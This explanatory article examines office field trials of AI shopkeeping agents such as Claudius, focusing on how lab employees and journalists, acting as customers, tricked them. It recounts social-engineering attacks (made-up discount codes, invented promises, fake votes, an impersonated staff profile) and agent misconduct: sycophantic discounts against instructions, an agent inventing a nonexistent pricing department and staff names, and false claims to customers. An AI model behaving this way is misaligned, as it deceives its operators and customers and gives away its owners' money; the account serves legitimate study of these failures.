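# Company employees as customers in field trials of AI shopkeeping agents

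## What are these trials, and who were the customers?

Since early 2025, several AI companies have let language models run small shops in their offices. The model chooses the stock, sets the prices and answers the customers, while people do the physical work. The best-known shop began as a refrigerator in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its customers were Anthropic's employees. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models for safety, supplied the software and filled the shelves. It has since put machines in the offices of other AI companies and in a newspaper's newsroom, and in 2026 it opened a shop and a café to the public.

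In this field, an agent is a model that makes decisions and acts on them through software tools instead of only answering questions. A shopkeeping agent decides what a shop stocks, sets prices and deals with customers over weeks or months. A staff trial is an experiment in which the customers work for the company that hosts the shop. The profits and blunders recorded in a staff trial depend partly on the agent and partly on the customer population, meaning the people who can buy from the shop and message its agent. In the early trials, those people knew how language models work and that the shop was an experiment.

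### How the office shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first account of the Anthropic shop, came out on 27 June 2025 and covers about a month of trading. The agent, which the team nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any conversation starts) made it the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of making a profit on popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. According to the prompt, a slot held about ten products and the storeroom about thirty of each, and Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee but answer questions for free. Anthropic told the agent that it did not have to stick to office snacks. The "vending machine" was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

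A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers build a scaffold, the set of instructions, tools, memory and procedures through which it works. The first scaffold gave Claudius web search, an email tool, a way to keep notes, control of the prices at the checkout, and access to Slack, the messaging service that Anthropic's staff use at work. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was too small for the whole history of the shop, so the agent had to write down things like the current balance and look them up later.

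Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, described the origins of this set-up in a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*. They built the first version in about three days, mostly by taking the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated test of a vending business, and replacing the simulated parts. They expected the agent to study sales figures and try out different snacks, and had not designed it to take special orders. Employees placed special orders anyway, and the conversation in Slack became the shop's main business. Andon Labs later built a machine with drawers to hold the unusual goods people asked for. The customers therefore influenced the experiment's design as well as its results from the first weeks.

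In the first trial, an order could start with a Slack message. One employee asked whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and Claudius searched the web and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

The next step in any order was for the agent to quote a price, which in the first trial it often did without any research. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published on 18 December 2025, describes what changed in the second phase. New prompts had the agent check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it answered, which tended to make prices higher and waits longer. The agent could now also see what the shop had paid for each item in stock, track customers and orders in customer-management software, and send a payment link so that the customer paid before the shop bought anything.

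During the first trial, the agent emailed what it thought were wholesalers, but its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. In the second phase, Claudius could browse real shopping sites, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so that it always had to check with a human before buying anything. By the time of the podcast interview, the agents could complete purchases on Amazon themselves.

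Once the goods had arrived, Andon Labs employees brought them to the office and restocked the shop. Customers took items and paid at the iPad or through Venmo, an American payment app. With nobody at a till, this was in effect an honour system. In the second phase, an employee told Claudius that several people had been taking things from the refrigerator without paying, and the agent had no way to trace them. One of the hosts of Latent Space mentioned a security camera, added later to check that people paid.

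People checked the agents' work as well as carrying boxes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) described a network of machines small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. Other language models scanned the agents' output for misconduct, and staff handled refunds manually. After a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million, an agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing the institute's algorithms, but a human reviewer stopped it. The agents made the business decisions, but people could intervene before many of those decisions took effect. The published losses are therefore those that occurred despite this oversight.

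Much of the later scaffold was a response to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and please the person it is talking to. Andon Labs found this tendency in all of its agents. Claudius gave discounts to people who asked for them, which Anthropic attributed to the model's training as a helpful assistant. For the second phase, the team therefore added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. The underlying model changed too, first to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

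In both phases, Anthropic added no special defences against jailbreaks, which are messages or conversations that get a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. Employees tried to jailbreak Claudius as soon as they could chat with it, by ordering sensitive items and asking how to make harmful substances. Claudius refused those requests, but it was much easier to talk into a bad deal.

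### The trials and who could buy

Before 2026 the customers were nearly all people who worked for AI companies or for firms close to them. In order, the main trials were these:

- Early 2025: Anthropic's San Francisco office, with its employees as customers. The shop was already open by the end of March.
- During 2025: xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which agreed to host a machine as Anthropic had, according to a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. The customers were again the people in the office.
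- By December 2025: a second machine for Anthropic's staff in San Francisco, and one each for its staff in New York and London, who had felt left out.
- Late 2025: the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters took the employees' place.
- By spring 2026: OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The newsletter article Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists machines there and at xAI.
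- April 2026: Andon Market in San Francisco, a shop open to anyone who walks in. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) covered the launch.
- Spring 2026: a café in Stockholm, also open to the public. Andon Labs handed its agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full authority over operations, as told in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

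Journalists also acted as customers in a shorter test, which had no shop. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at the magazine Fortune sent orders to an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for the attendees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that they immediately tried to break it.

The sums were small. In August 2025 Andon Labs counted seven machines in the offices of AI and "AI-adjacent" companies, six different language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, an average of roughly $2,000 a machine and $28 a user. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. The scale seems to have been similar later, when Seymour Cash sent Claudius a message celebrating a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target. In a business this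 small, one determined customer or one badly priced batch of stock can noticeably change the results. The August totals combine different offices and models, so they cannot be used to compare one company's staff with another's.

Of these trials, those on premises open to the public are the easiest to check for whether they are still running in late 2026. On 12 November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, described the café as open, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. Andon Market was trading in September, when Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed the account of a reporter who had bought a soda there.

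Less information is available about the office machines. In spring 2026 the newsletter Sources reported that Anthropic's machine was still operating at its headquarters, and Petersson told Latent Space that most of the AI labs now had one. On 2 June Lichtenberg quoted him again, saying that after six months the Anthropic machine had been doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring". He spoke as if it were still running. It is less certain whether it and the machines at OpenAI and xAI kept trading through the autumn. The newsroom machine went bankrupt, and at least one office machine seems to be gone, since Backlund spoke in the past tense of the one at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed his company.

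### Why the customers were staff

Anthropic's employees first became the customers because Andon Labs needed somewhere to put a machine. Its founders wanted to move Vending-Bench out of simulation, but Petersson told Latent Space that a public place "would probably not really work" because people would vandalise it. Anthropic had been one of Andon Labs' early clients, for unpublished tests of whether its models had dangerous capabilities. The founders pitched the idea to the people they already worked with there, who thought it sounded fun and gave them the space.

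The risk of vandalism was a guess, though a reasonable one for an unattended refrigerator full of goods. The two public premises of 2026 do not test it, because both have human staff on site. In this account, Anthropic was willing to host the trial, and its employees became the customers because they worked in the building. Nobody had first looked for a typical group of shoppers.

The host labs also benefited. Petersson recalled that the machines gave the labs' researchers a reason to chat with their own models and showed them how a model behaved in situations unlike its training. Simulation could not offer this. Asked how real people differed from the simulated buyers in Vending-Bench, Backlund called humans "out of distribution", a term for inputs unlike those a system was built on. Petersson, his co-founder, added that the humans at Anthropic were a very narrow distribution.

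Andon Labs came to see that narrowness as an advantage. Companies often pay specialists for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws before others do. Employees of AI companies did it unasked. Andon Labs reported that on most days people made several attempts to fool or jailbreak each machine's agent, and described this as a way to crowdsource safety testing. Anthropic saw its employees' mischief the same way. When their interest waned in late 2025, Anthropic looked for new attackers and gave Wall Street Journal reporters control of Claudius in a setting the company did not manage.

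Until Andon Market opened, the customers in the main trials were either people who happened to be on the premises or people whom the organisers had invited to make trouble. Both were sensible choices for finding faults in an agent, but neither was meant to show what a shop would earn from people who only want a drink. Andon Labs conceded in its August 2025 report that constant attempts to trick the agents might make the trials less realistic. It considered this acceptable for the time being, and said it might turn to less hostile settings if models improved and came to recognise how unusual their situation was.

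## How do a lab's employees differ from ordinary shop customers?

In its first report on the office shop, Anthropic called its employees "not entirely typical customers". They knew about language models and the experiment, liked to play with the agent, and sometimes tried to trick it. They were also probably well paid, had free snacks nearby, dealt with the agent in a shared chat channel, and had a stake in the company that hosted it. Each of these traits should affect the results differently, although they are easy to treat as one because the same people had them all. For example, a taste for jokes should increase sales of odd goods, while free drinks in the next refrigerator should reduce sales of ordinary ones.

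Some of these differences belong to the people and would follow them to any shop. For example, an engineer who knows how to jailbreak a model could use that knowledge elsewhere. Other differences come from the setting and would affect any customer. A librarian with access to the same chat channel would see the same discount codes. If the people caused the losses, the same agent should do better with other customers, but if the setting caused them, similar trouble should occur in any shop with the same setting.

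The table shows how each difference should change the results compared with an ordinary shop. These are expectations, because no trial changed one difference while keeping the others constant.

| Difference | Belongs to | Losses | Sales | Reported failures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge of models | People | Up, if it makes tricks work better | Little effect | Up, because staff recognise errors | Staff clearly had it; weak evidence that it cost money |
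| Playfulness | People | Up or down, depending on the agent's prices | Up, mostly for unusual goods | Up | Strong |
| Adversarial intent | People, with encouragement from the setting | Up | More items, less money for each | Up | Strong that it existed; no published share |
| Knowledge of the study | Setting | Probably up | Probably up | Up | Staff clearly knew; nobody measured the effect |
| High income | People | Little effect | Up for expensive goods | Little effect | Weak |
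| Free office snacks | Setting | Slightly up, through unsold stock | Down for ordinary snacks | Little effect | One clear example |
| Shared chat channel | Setting | Up when a trick spreads, down when a warning does | Up | Up | Several good examples |
| Stake in the host company | People and setting | Unclear | Unclear | Up | Weak |

### What the employees brought with them

People at AI companies know more about language models than most shoppers do, but this knowledge may not have cost the shop much money. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that employees tried jailbreaks that had been familiar a year earlier, such as claiming that a kidnapped grandmother would die unless the model obeyed. Claudius mostly resisted these. One employee got a free bag of chips by telling a hard-luck story about being poor and losing his food stamps, which takes no knowledge of language models.

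Technical knowledge probably had more effect on which failures people noticed. When Claudius promised to deliver goods in person, Anthropic's employees pointed out that a language model cannot do so. A Wall Street Journal journalist seems to have been more trusting. Her colleague Joanna Stern recalled, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, finding her searching for cash beside the machine because Claudius had said it had left some there for her. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but customers who know about hallucinations, models' confident false statements, should report more of them and be harmed less by them.

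The evidence for playfulness is stronger because it also comes from an outside observer. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article based on visits to Anthropic, describes employees who expected the shop to be fun. One asked for browser cookies to eat, a strong grain alcohol and methamphetamine. Another asked about broadswords and flails, and Claudius politely declined to stock medieval weapons. Petersson thought the agent had become the biggest source of in-jokes at every company with a machine. When the agent could supply an item requested as a joke, the request led to a sale.

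None of the trials published its customers' incomes, so the evidence is indirect. One Anthropic employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius did not take up the offer. The offer could be a sign of plenty of spare money, but it could also have been a joke or a test of whether the agent would recognise a profit. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* shows a more ordinary customer, an employee who complained to the agent about having just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet. Somebody on a tighter budget might have checked the price first.

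The employees' stake in Anthropic could have made them either kinder to the shop or harder on it. They had reason to want Claude to improve, and finding its flaws was one way to help. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told CBS News that a member of his team had tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying that it had already agreed to a discount. Finding weaknesses in Claude was part of that person's job. Other employees used the same Slack channel to warn the agent about bad business decisions. These examples don't show which kind of behaviour was more common or whether loyalty to the company influenced either.

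### What the office added

The employees knew they were taking part in the project, which Lewis-Kraus called a "company-wide dress rehearsal". People may behave differently when they know someone is studying them, an effect researchers call reactivity. Because they knew about the experiment, the employees may have felt free to misbehave, since a successful trick was useful to the researchers and did little harm. No trial compared the employees with customers who did not know about the experiment.

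The free snacks and drinks at the office would have affected any customer's purchases, whatever their income or sense of humour. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 beside an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after customers pointed this out. Weak sales of Coke Zero in that office are therefore poor evidence of demand for cold drinks where they aren't free.

The shared channel probably mattered more. Colleagues could read a Slack conversation in which someone talked the agent into a discount and then ask for the same thing, whereas customers in most shops don't see each other's negotiations. This is spillover, the effect of one customer's dealings with the agent on what other customers do or are offered. Anthropic reported that after people had talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already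 quoted. One customer's negotiating could therefore make the shop lose money on sales to customers who had not negotiated.

Warnings could spread in the same way. In an example from Andon Labs, an agent started a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. Several customers joined in, but one whom the agent treated as a trusted adviser warned it about its finances. The agent then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Results in a shared channel therefore depend on the order in which people speak, since an earlier warning might have left few orders to cancel.

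### How often did people attack the agent?

An adversarial customer is one who tries to make the agent break its rules or act against the shop's interest, for gain, for fun or as a test. Anthropic employees began trying this as soon as they could chat with Claudius, and Graham told CBS News that it "kept getting scammed by our employees". Andon Labs has given the most specific account of frequency, reporting several attempts on most days at every machine. This covers any attempt to make an agent misbehave, without separating successes from failures.

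Neither company published the share of customers or messages that were adversarial, and the two shares could be very different. Andon Labs had roughly 70 users for each machine at the time. If people made three adversarial attempts at a machine each working day, or about 65 a month, nearly every user might have tried once a month, or three users might have tried every day. The first pattern would make such attempts a general habit of AI company staff, whereas a public shop with thousands of visitors might easily have three customers who try every day.

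The attempts seem not to have been evenly spread among employees, since Anthropic's follow-up says that Claudius remained an easy target for "some of the more adversarial testers among our staff". The closest figure to a count of attempts is the number of times Claudius asked Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, for permission to treat customers leniently. According to Anthropic, Seymour Cash denied over a hundred of these requests and approved about eight times as many, for a total of at least 900. This total is not a count of attacks, because people with genuine complaints about late or missing orders also ask for refunds.

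### Who counts as adversarial?

Any such count would depend on which borderline cases it included. Haggling alone should not make a customer adversarial. A lower price is against the shop's interest in a narrow sense, but a sale at a small discount can suit both sides. The red team member who invented an earlier promise, by contrast, used social engineering, which means using false claims about identity, authority or facts to get someone, here an agent, to act.

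Some requests fall between honest haggling and fraud. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) described a customer at the Stockholm café who asked for a 99% discount and got it. He used this example to show how good people are at putting agents under pressure, but the customer does not seem to have lied. The request was adversarial only because no sensible café would agree to it, as the customer presumably knew. An agent can also lose money by treating all bargaining as an attack. After Andon Labs replaced the café's Gemini model with GPT, an influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. The agent refused, and Petersson thought it might have turned down a good deal.

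A customer who orders something as a joke but pays full price is not adversarial. The Anthropic employee who first asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, did so light-heartedly, and the shop could have earned a good margin on it. Claudius lost money on the cubes partly because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it would have lost some of that money even if every buyer had been honest. The size of the losses is therefore a poor measure of how hostile the customers were.

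A tester who tries to make the agent fail may help the shop by reporting the flaw. Petersson did this himself in one of the Slack channels. He complained that he was the only person there from outside the company and asked who made sure that prices were fair. The agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, described a pricing department that did not exist. When he asked for names, it made up four. The shop lost no money, but Andon Labs published the exchange as a case of deception. Testers like this increase the number of reported failures without increasing losses, so a trial with many of them can look worse than it was financially.

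The hardest case to classify is a customer who accepts an absurd offer that the agent made unprompted. During the $1 Happy Hour, a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, was on the menu, and the agent said yes, for $1. The customer had not argued for that price or claimed anything false. Taking an advertised bargain is normal, but looking for the most expensive thing to which it might apply is closer to a test. The published messages do not show which the customer intended. A count based on intentions might therefore leave this customer out, even though the possible damage would rank near the top.

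### Did the people or the setting matter more?

Tests by journalists offer a rough comparison, because they put different people in a similar setting. In the Fortune test, one editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead to make a request look official. Lichtenberg reported that the agent rejected it. The journalists did not work for an AI lab, so this kind of behaviour is not limited to lab employees. The software developer Simon Willison reached a similar view from his own reaction to Anthropic's first report in June 2025. He immediately wondered whether the staff could resist tricking the machine, then asked, "Who among us wouldn't be tempted". But journalists are curious by profession, and both newsrooms had accepted an invitation to test an agent, so their behaviour does not show what people would do without that invitation.

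The Journal's trial also allows a comparison between a small and a large group of the same type of customer. According to To Vima, Claudius kept strictly to the rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. After the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists, Claudius's resistance weakened as they kept negotiating. Since everyone came from one newsroom, the change suggests that the size of the group matters as well as who is in it. The trial does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger group also wrote more messages. Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that the growing history had filled the model's context window and made it lose track of its instructions. The larger group may also have included more determined individuals.

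None of the published trials observed lab employees in an ordinary shop, with no chat channel and no announced experiment. Without that comparison, we can say that the setting contributed to the attacks, but not how much the employees' own character and knowledge added.

### How the agent may change its customers

Even within one company, the customers changed as new offices joined and some of the original customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Andon Labs' founders also suspected that customers adapted to the model they dealt with. In 2025 they compared Anthropic, where the agent was a Claude model, with xAI, where it was a Grok model. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the chats were "pretty similar" and that people at both companies tried to jailbreak the agent. But he found Grok harder to jailbreak and thought this might have led to more sophisticated attempts. Claude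 was more emotional, and Anthropic's employees treated it more like a pet or mascot.

When the interviewer asked whether a number supported the claim that Grok was harder to jailbreak, Petersson said it was only a qualitative observation. The machine at xAI had been running for weeks, while Anthropic's employees had had months to get to know theirs. Backlund also said the founders could not say much about the differences they saw.

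Lewis-Kraus provides independent support for one half of the comparison. He found that Anthropic's employees gossiped about Claude the way people at other technology companies gossip about executives. But Andon Labs had encouraged this affection. Its founders wanted the shopkeeper to be a kind of mascot, chose the name Claudius with that in mind, and later gave their agents a memory of individual customers to make the conversations more fun. Some of the difference between the two offices may therefore come from the agent's design rather than from the employees or the underlying model.

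If Petersson's impression is right, the number and type of attacks depend partly on the agent. A model that is harder to fool may discourage casual jokers while attracting people who enjoy a challenge. Andon Labs then could not assume that the same employees would attack a new model as often, or in the same way, as they attacked the old one.

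## How did employees get the agent to lose money?

Employees usually got goods or money out of the agent by simple means. In some of the published cases they asked, and in others they lied or pushed a generous offer from the agent further. Only one case depended on access that outsiders would not have had. Many of the biggest deals fell through before anyone bought or delivered anything, so the shops lost far less than the agents' messages suggest.

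### Asking for a better price

In the first phase, Claudius gave away goods as well as issuing the discount codes that employees talked it into. Anthropic reported that the free items ranged from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Petersson said on Latent Space that people would ask for free items, and that a helpful assistant naturally says yes. Claudius treated each request for a product as a job to carry out, whereas Andon Labs had wanted it to think like an entrepreneur, who might wait to see whether five other people wanted the product too.

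Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. According to one employee, they made up 99% of its customers. A discount that large loses money on any item listed at less than a third above its cost. For example, a drink that cost the shop $3 and had a list price of $3.75 would sell for $2.81. When the employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point. After further discussion it announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase.

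After Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But Seymour Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and Anthropic pointed out that both gave up all the revenue from a sale. A full refund costs a shop as much revenue as five 20% discounts on the same item. Anthropic published only the relative changes, so it is unclear whether the total given away rose or fell.

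Backlund's account on Latent Space helps explain why the new manager, Seymour Cash, was so lenient. Claudius would tell Seymour Cash that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. Customers therefore only had to win over Claudius.

In the second phase, some employees sought larger gains by asking for gold bars at less than the market price. They could then have resold the gold at a profit, a practice called arbitrage. Because gold has a public price, a buyer can tell immediately whether a quote is too low, and can take advantage of it without making up a reason for a discount. Anthropic described these as attempts and did not report that any succeeded.

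### Telling the agent something false

Other employees got their discounts by lying. Lewis-Kraus reported that some made up discount codes, and that one of them got 100% off. The red team member who got $200 out of Claudius did so by inventing an earlier promise. According to CBS News, scams like this one happened often in the shop's early days.

Both tricks probably worked better because the agent had a poor memory and relied on its own notes. If Claudius found no record of a code or a promise, it couldn't tell from the notes whether the customer was lying or it had failed to write the information down. A human shopkeeper with a bad memory would have the same problem, but would probably become suspicious when the forgotten promises always favoured the customer.

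The largest false claim came in an election to choose Seymour Cash's name, which Andon Labs had asked Claudius to organise. One participant suggested "Jimmy Apples". As Petersson told the story on Latent Space, the participant convinced Claudius that he was in touch with Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, and that every Apple employee had voted for the name. Claudius added 164,000 votes to the total. Petersson had told The Cognitive Revolution much the same story in 2025, as an example of how easy the agent still was to fool. The trick took only about two messages and required no knowledge of language models.

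The same election briefly made an employee named Mihir chief executive. In Anthropic's account, Mihir proposed the name "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed a colleague who said, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. When the colleague suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the role to Seymour Cash.

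Petersson remembered instead that the man himself persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, got his friends to vote for him and resigned the next day. Anthropic's version requires only an unsupported claim, without the help of friends. Neither version includes any loss of money, but the chief executive was supposed to rule on discounts, so a customer who held the position for longer could have approved his own discounts.

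Customers could also gain authority without winning an election. Andon Labs described an agent that created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. The customer who prompted the email about licensing algorithms had gained authority by pretending to have a $1 million budget, which the agent treated as real although it could not confirm that the money existed.

People copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A customer without access to the company's chat system could not have done this, however persuasive.

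### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

The most elaborate bad deal in Andon Labs' report, which involved no lie, began during the $1 "Happy Hour" run by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4. A customer whom Andon Labs called Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked whether he could buy credit to use later. The agent proposed $50 of credit for $1, a 98% discount if he later spent the credit at normal prices.

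Another customer, Ben, then asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. At first the agent misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless because Ben would only have been paying in advance. But Ben asked it to do the maths correctly, and the agent agreed that 1,000 credits of $50 each came to $50,000. It called the sale an "incredible business investment".

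Ben then asked to pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, and the agent agreed to that too. The table shows how each version of the deal would have affected the shop.

| Stage of the deal | Cash received | Credit owed to Ben | Loss on paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's first reading | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| After Ben corrected the arithmetic | $1,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| After Ben paid with his own credit | $0 | $49,000 | $49,000 |

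The last step removed the only money the shop stood to receive, and Ben no longer had to risk anything. It did not increase the loss on paper, because the shop gave up $1,000 in cash but also owed Ben $1,000 less. The agent then subtracted $13 for his other Happy Hour orders and recorded a remaining credit of $48,987.

Ben had to do some multiplication and be bold enough to keep going. The agent had offered the price itself, and his correction was accurate. A less persistent customer might have accepted the agent's mistake or been too embarrassed to ask for 1,000 credits at all.

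A customer's earlier request may have made the agent easier to push. Someone had asked it to include a trust score and a business score for the customer in every message. It gave Ben ten out of ten on both throughout the negotiation, and Andon Labs thought it was trying much harder to improve these scores than to make a profit. Anthropic's employees later exploited the same weakness harmlessly by getting Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off.

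The $1 Tesla Cybertruck took even less effort than the credits. The customer asked a single question, and the agent added the Cybertruck to an order that already contained three tungsten cubes for $3 and a $10 bundle of goods, bringing the total to $14.

### Why did longer stories work better?

Claudius still refused requests for dangerous goods and harmful instructions, and it mostly resisted short emotional appeals, although the story about food stamps worked.

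The model's general training may explain why the agent refused these requests but accepted bad deals. A request for methamphetamine looks wrong in almost any conversation, but recognising that a $1 price is too low requires comparing it with what the product costs. Petersson said on The Cognitive Revolution that a model would answer correctly if asked directly whether an action was bad or illegal, but might fail to identify the problem when someone was tricking it into taking that action.

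Backlund added that conversation length made a large difference. Claude was usually good at resisting a trick that took one or two messages, but he thought Claude always ended up believing someone who slowly built up a story over ten or more.

This is plausibly because a language model produces each reply from the text in its context window. After ten messages, that text includes the customer's story and the agent's earlier replies, some of which may accept parts of the story. The customer can then ask for something that would have seemed strange at the start but follows from what the agent has agreed to. The instruction to make a profit may still be there, but it is now a smaller part of the text.

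Backlund's observation is only an impression, since he gave no count of long conversations in which the agent held firm. People who received a firm refusal may have given up after a message or two, and the conversations that reached ten messages would then be the ones that had been going well for the customer. The people who kept writing may also have been more persuasive, so the length of the conversation may not have caused all of their success.

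Some of the published cases didn't need a long conversation. The Apple votes and the free chips took only a couple of messages, and the Cybertruck took one question. Customers who wanted a bargain could often get one immediately. Long conversations seem to have mattered most when the customer wanted the agent to believe something it had reason to doubt.

Sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing the customer ahead of following instructions, can explain those quick bargains without any deception by employees. Andon Labs found that its agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

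In a longer conversation, sycophancy probably combined with gullibility. An agent has to contradict a person to reject their false story. If it avoids doing so in the second message, the third builds on a claim it has already left unchallenged. Andon Labs found that when its own staff or a well-meaning customer reminded an agent to think about profit and whether its plans were feasible, the agent often got back on track. The agent could therefore recognise a bad deal, but its judgement depended heavily on what people had recently said to it.

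Anthropic and Andon Labs both blamed the losses on the model's training to be helpful. This explanation fits the cases well, but neither company tested it by running the same shop with a differently trained model. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low and was running on the latest Sonnet model. That is consistent with the explanation, but the agent's instructions and tools had also changed since the first trial.

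### How much money did the shops really lose?

A shop has a loss on paper when its agent promises goods or credit worth more than the customer will pay. It loses real money only when it spends cash or hands over goods on those terms. In the Happy Hour case, the paper loss was far larger than the real one. The agent estimated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. The estimated cost was roughly 35 times the total sales of all seven Andon Labs machines up to that point.

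The shop could never have spent that much. The agent estimated that the shop had about $1,001 in its account, and it ended up cancelling Happy Hour orders. Even that estimate may be wrong, because the agent described Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash although it had agreed to let him pay with credit. Andon Labs called the credit sale in effect a direct loss of $49,000, but the shop would have lost that much only if Ben had spent the credit, and the report does not say that he received any goods for it.

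Human review stopped other deals. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs was lenient about what the agents bought but always checked large purchases. If someone had jailbroken an agent into ordering, say, a $6,000 titanium cube, the staff would not have bought it. The same check kept the $5 MacBook deal from going further, since a person still had to place the order.

This protection applied when the shop bought something. It did much less for goods already in the refrigerator, because a customer with a discount code could take them without anyone ordering anything. The agent needed help to give away expensive things but not cheap ones, which may be why the confirmed losses from tricks are mostly small, such as a bag of chips, a free cube and $200.

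The largest documented fall in the first shop's value came in April 2025. Lewis-Kraus reported that an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut Claudius's net worth by 17% in a single day, and Anthropic also attributed the steepest drop to buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than they had cost. The agent had set prices without research, and made-up discount codes may have added to the losses. A check on purchases would not have caught the problem, because the cubes were reasonable to buy if sold at the right price.

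Neither company published a total for the money lost to tricks and requests, or compared it with the money lost to the agents' other mistakes. In Anthropic's second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although employees still found ways to fool Claudius. The tricks were evidently too small or too rare by then to cancel out the profit on ordinary sales in most weeks. But Anthropic combined the figures for all its locations, so one shop could still have been losing money.

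### Did the employees need to be experts?

The cases above can be grouped into twelve, according to what the customer needed.

| What the customer needed | Cases | Known cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request | Discount codes and reduced quotes; free goods; cheap gold; the $1 Cybertruck | Real losses on discounts and free goods; none reported for gold or the Cybertruck |
| A request and some arithmetic | The $50,000 of credit | No confirmed cash loss |
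| A false claim | Made-up discount codes; the invented promise; the food stamps story; the Apple votes; the human chief executive; the $1 million budget | Discounted goods, $200 and a bag of chips; none reported for the other three |
| Access to the company's chat system | The $5 MacBooks | No order placed |

None of the twelve cases clearly required expert knowledge of language models. Any customer who could message the agent could have managed five of them just by asking, and six more by lying. Only the MacBook case required a privilege that came with being an employee, although the human chief executive may have needed colleagues to vote for him.

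These numbers show which kinds of trick worked but are a poor guide to how often people used them, since the first row alone covers many separate discounts. Anthropic and Andon Labs may also have preferred to publish cases that were funny and easy to explain, which would leave out more technical attacks. But the well-known jailbreaks they did describe mostly failed, while ordinary requests and simple lies succeeded.

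The employees' expertise may have mattered more in deciding what to ask for than in the conversation itself. Someone who knows that language models tend to agree with people has a good reason to ask for 1,000 credits, while a customer who expects a shop to refuse may never ask, even though the agent would have said yes.

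## What did employees buy, and what does that say about demand?

Employees could ask for almost anything, so the shop stocked largely what they requested. Besides snacks and drinks, they ordered metal cubes and company merchandise, and asked for drinks from abroad. Few office vending machines sell such things. The trials probably uncovered some real demand that ordinary machines miss, but much of the demand depended on circumstances that few other offices share.

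### How a joke became a product line

The shop's best-known product began when one employee joked about wanting a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that a one-inch cube weighs about 315 grams. TIME reported that other employees joined in until the cubes became an office meme. Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team who worked on the project, told the magazine that at some point it became funny for lots of people to order tungsten cubes from an AI in charge of a refrigerator. Claudius bought about 40 cubes and later called this part of its business "specialty metal items".

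Tungsten cubes were already a joke in technology circles. In 2021 they became a fad among cryptocurrency enthusiasts on Twitter, who enjoyed how surprisingly heavy the small cubes felt. The Anthropic employee who asked for one may well have had that fad in mind. In an office where nobody knew the joke, the request would probably have puzzled people, and the agent might have sold one cube instead of 40.

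Tungsten cubes were a fad, which made it hard to plan stock around them. Most people need only one, and part of the fun was that colleagues were buying them too. The first batch ended up as paperweights around the office. But interest lasted longer than the joke might suggest. In the third quarter of 2025, Seymour Cash was still telling Claudius to watch tungsten quotes, and the second phase brought new offices and cubes engraved with logos.

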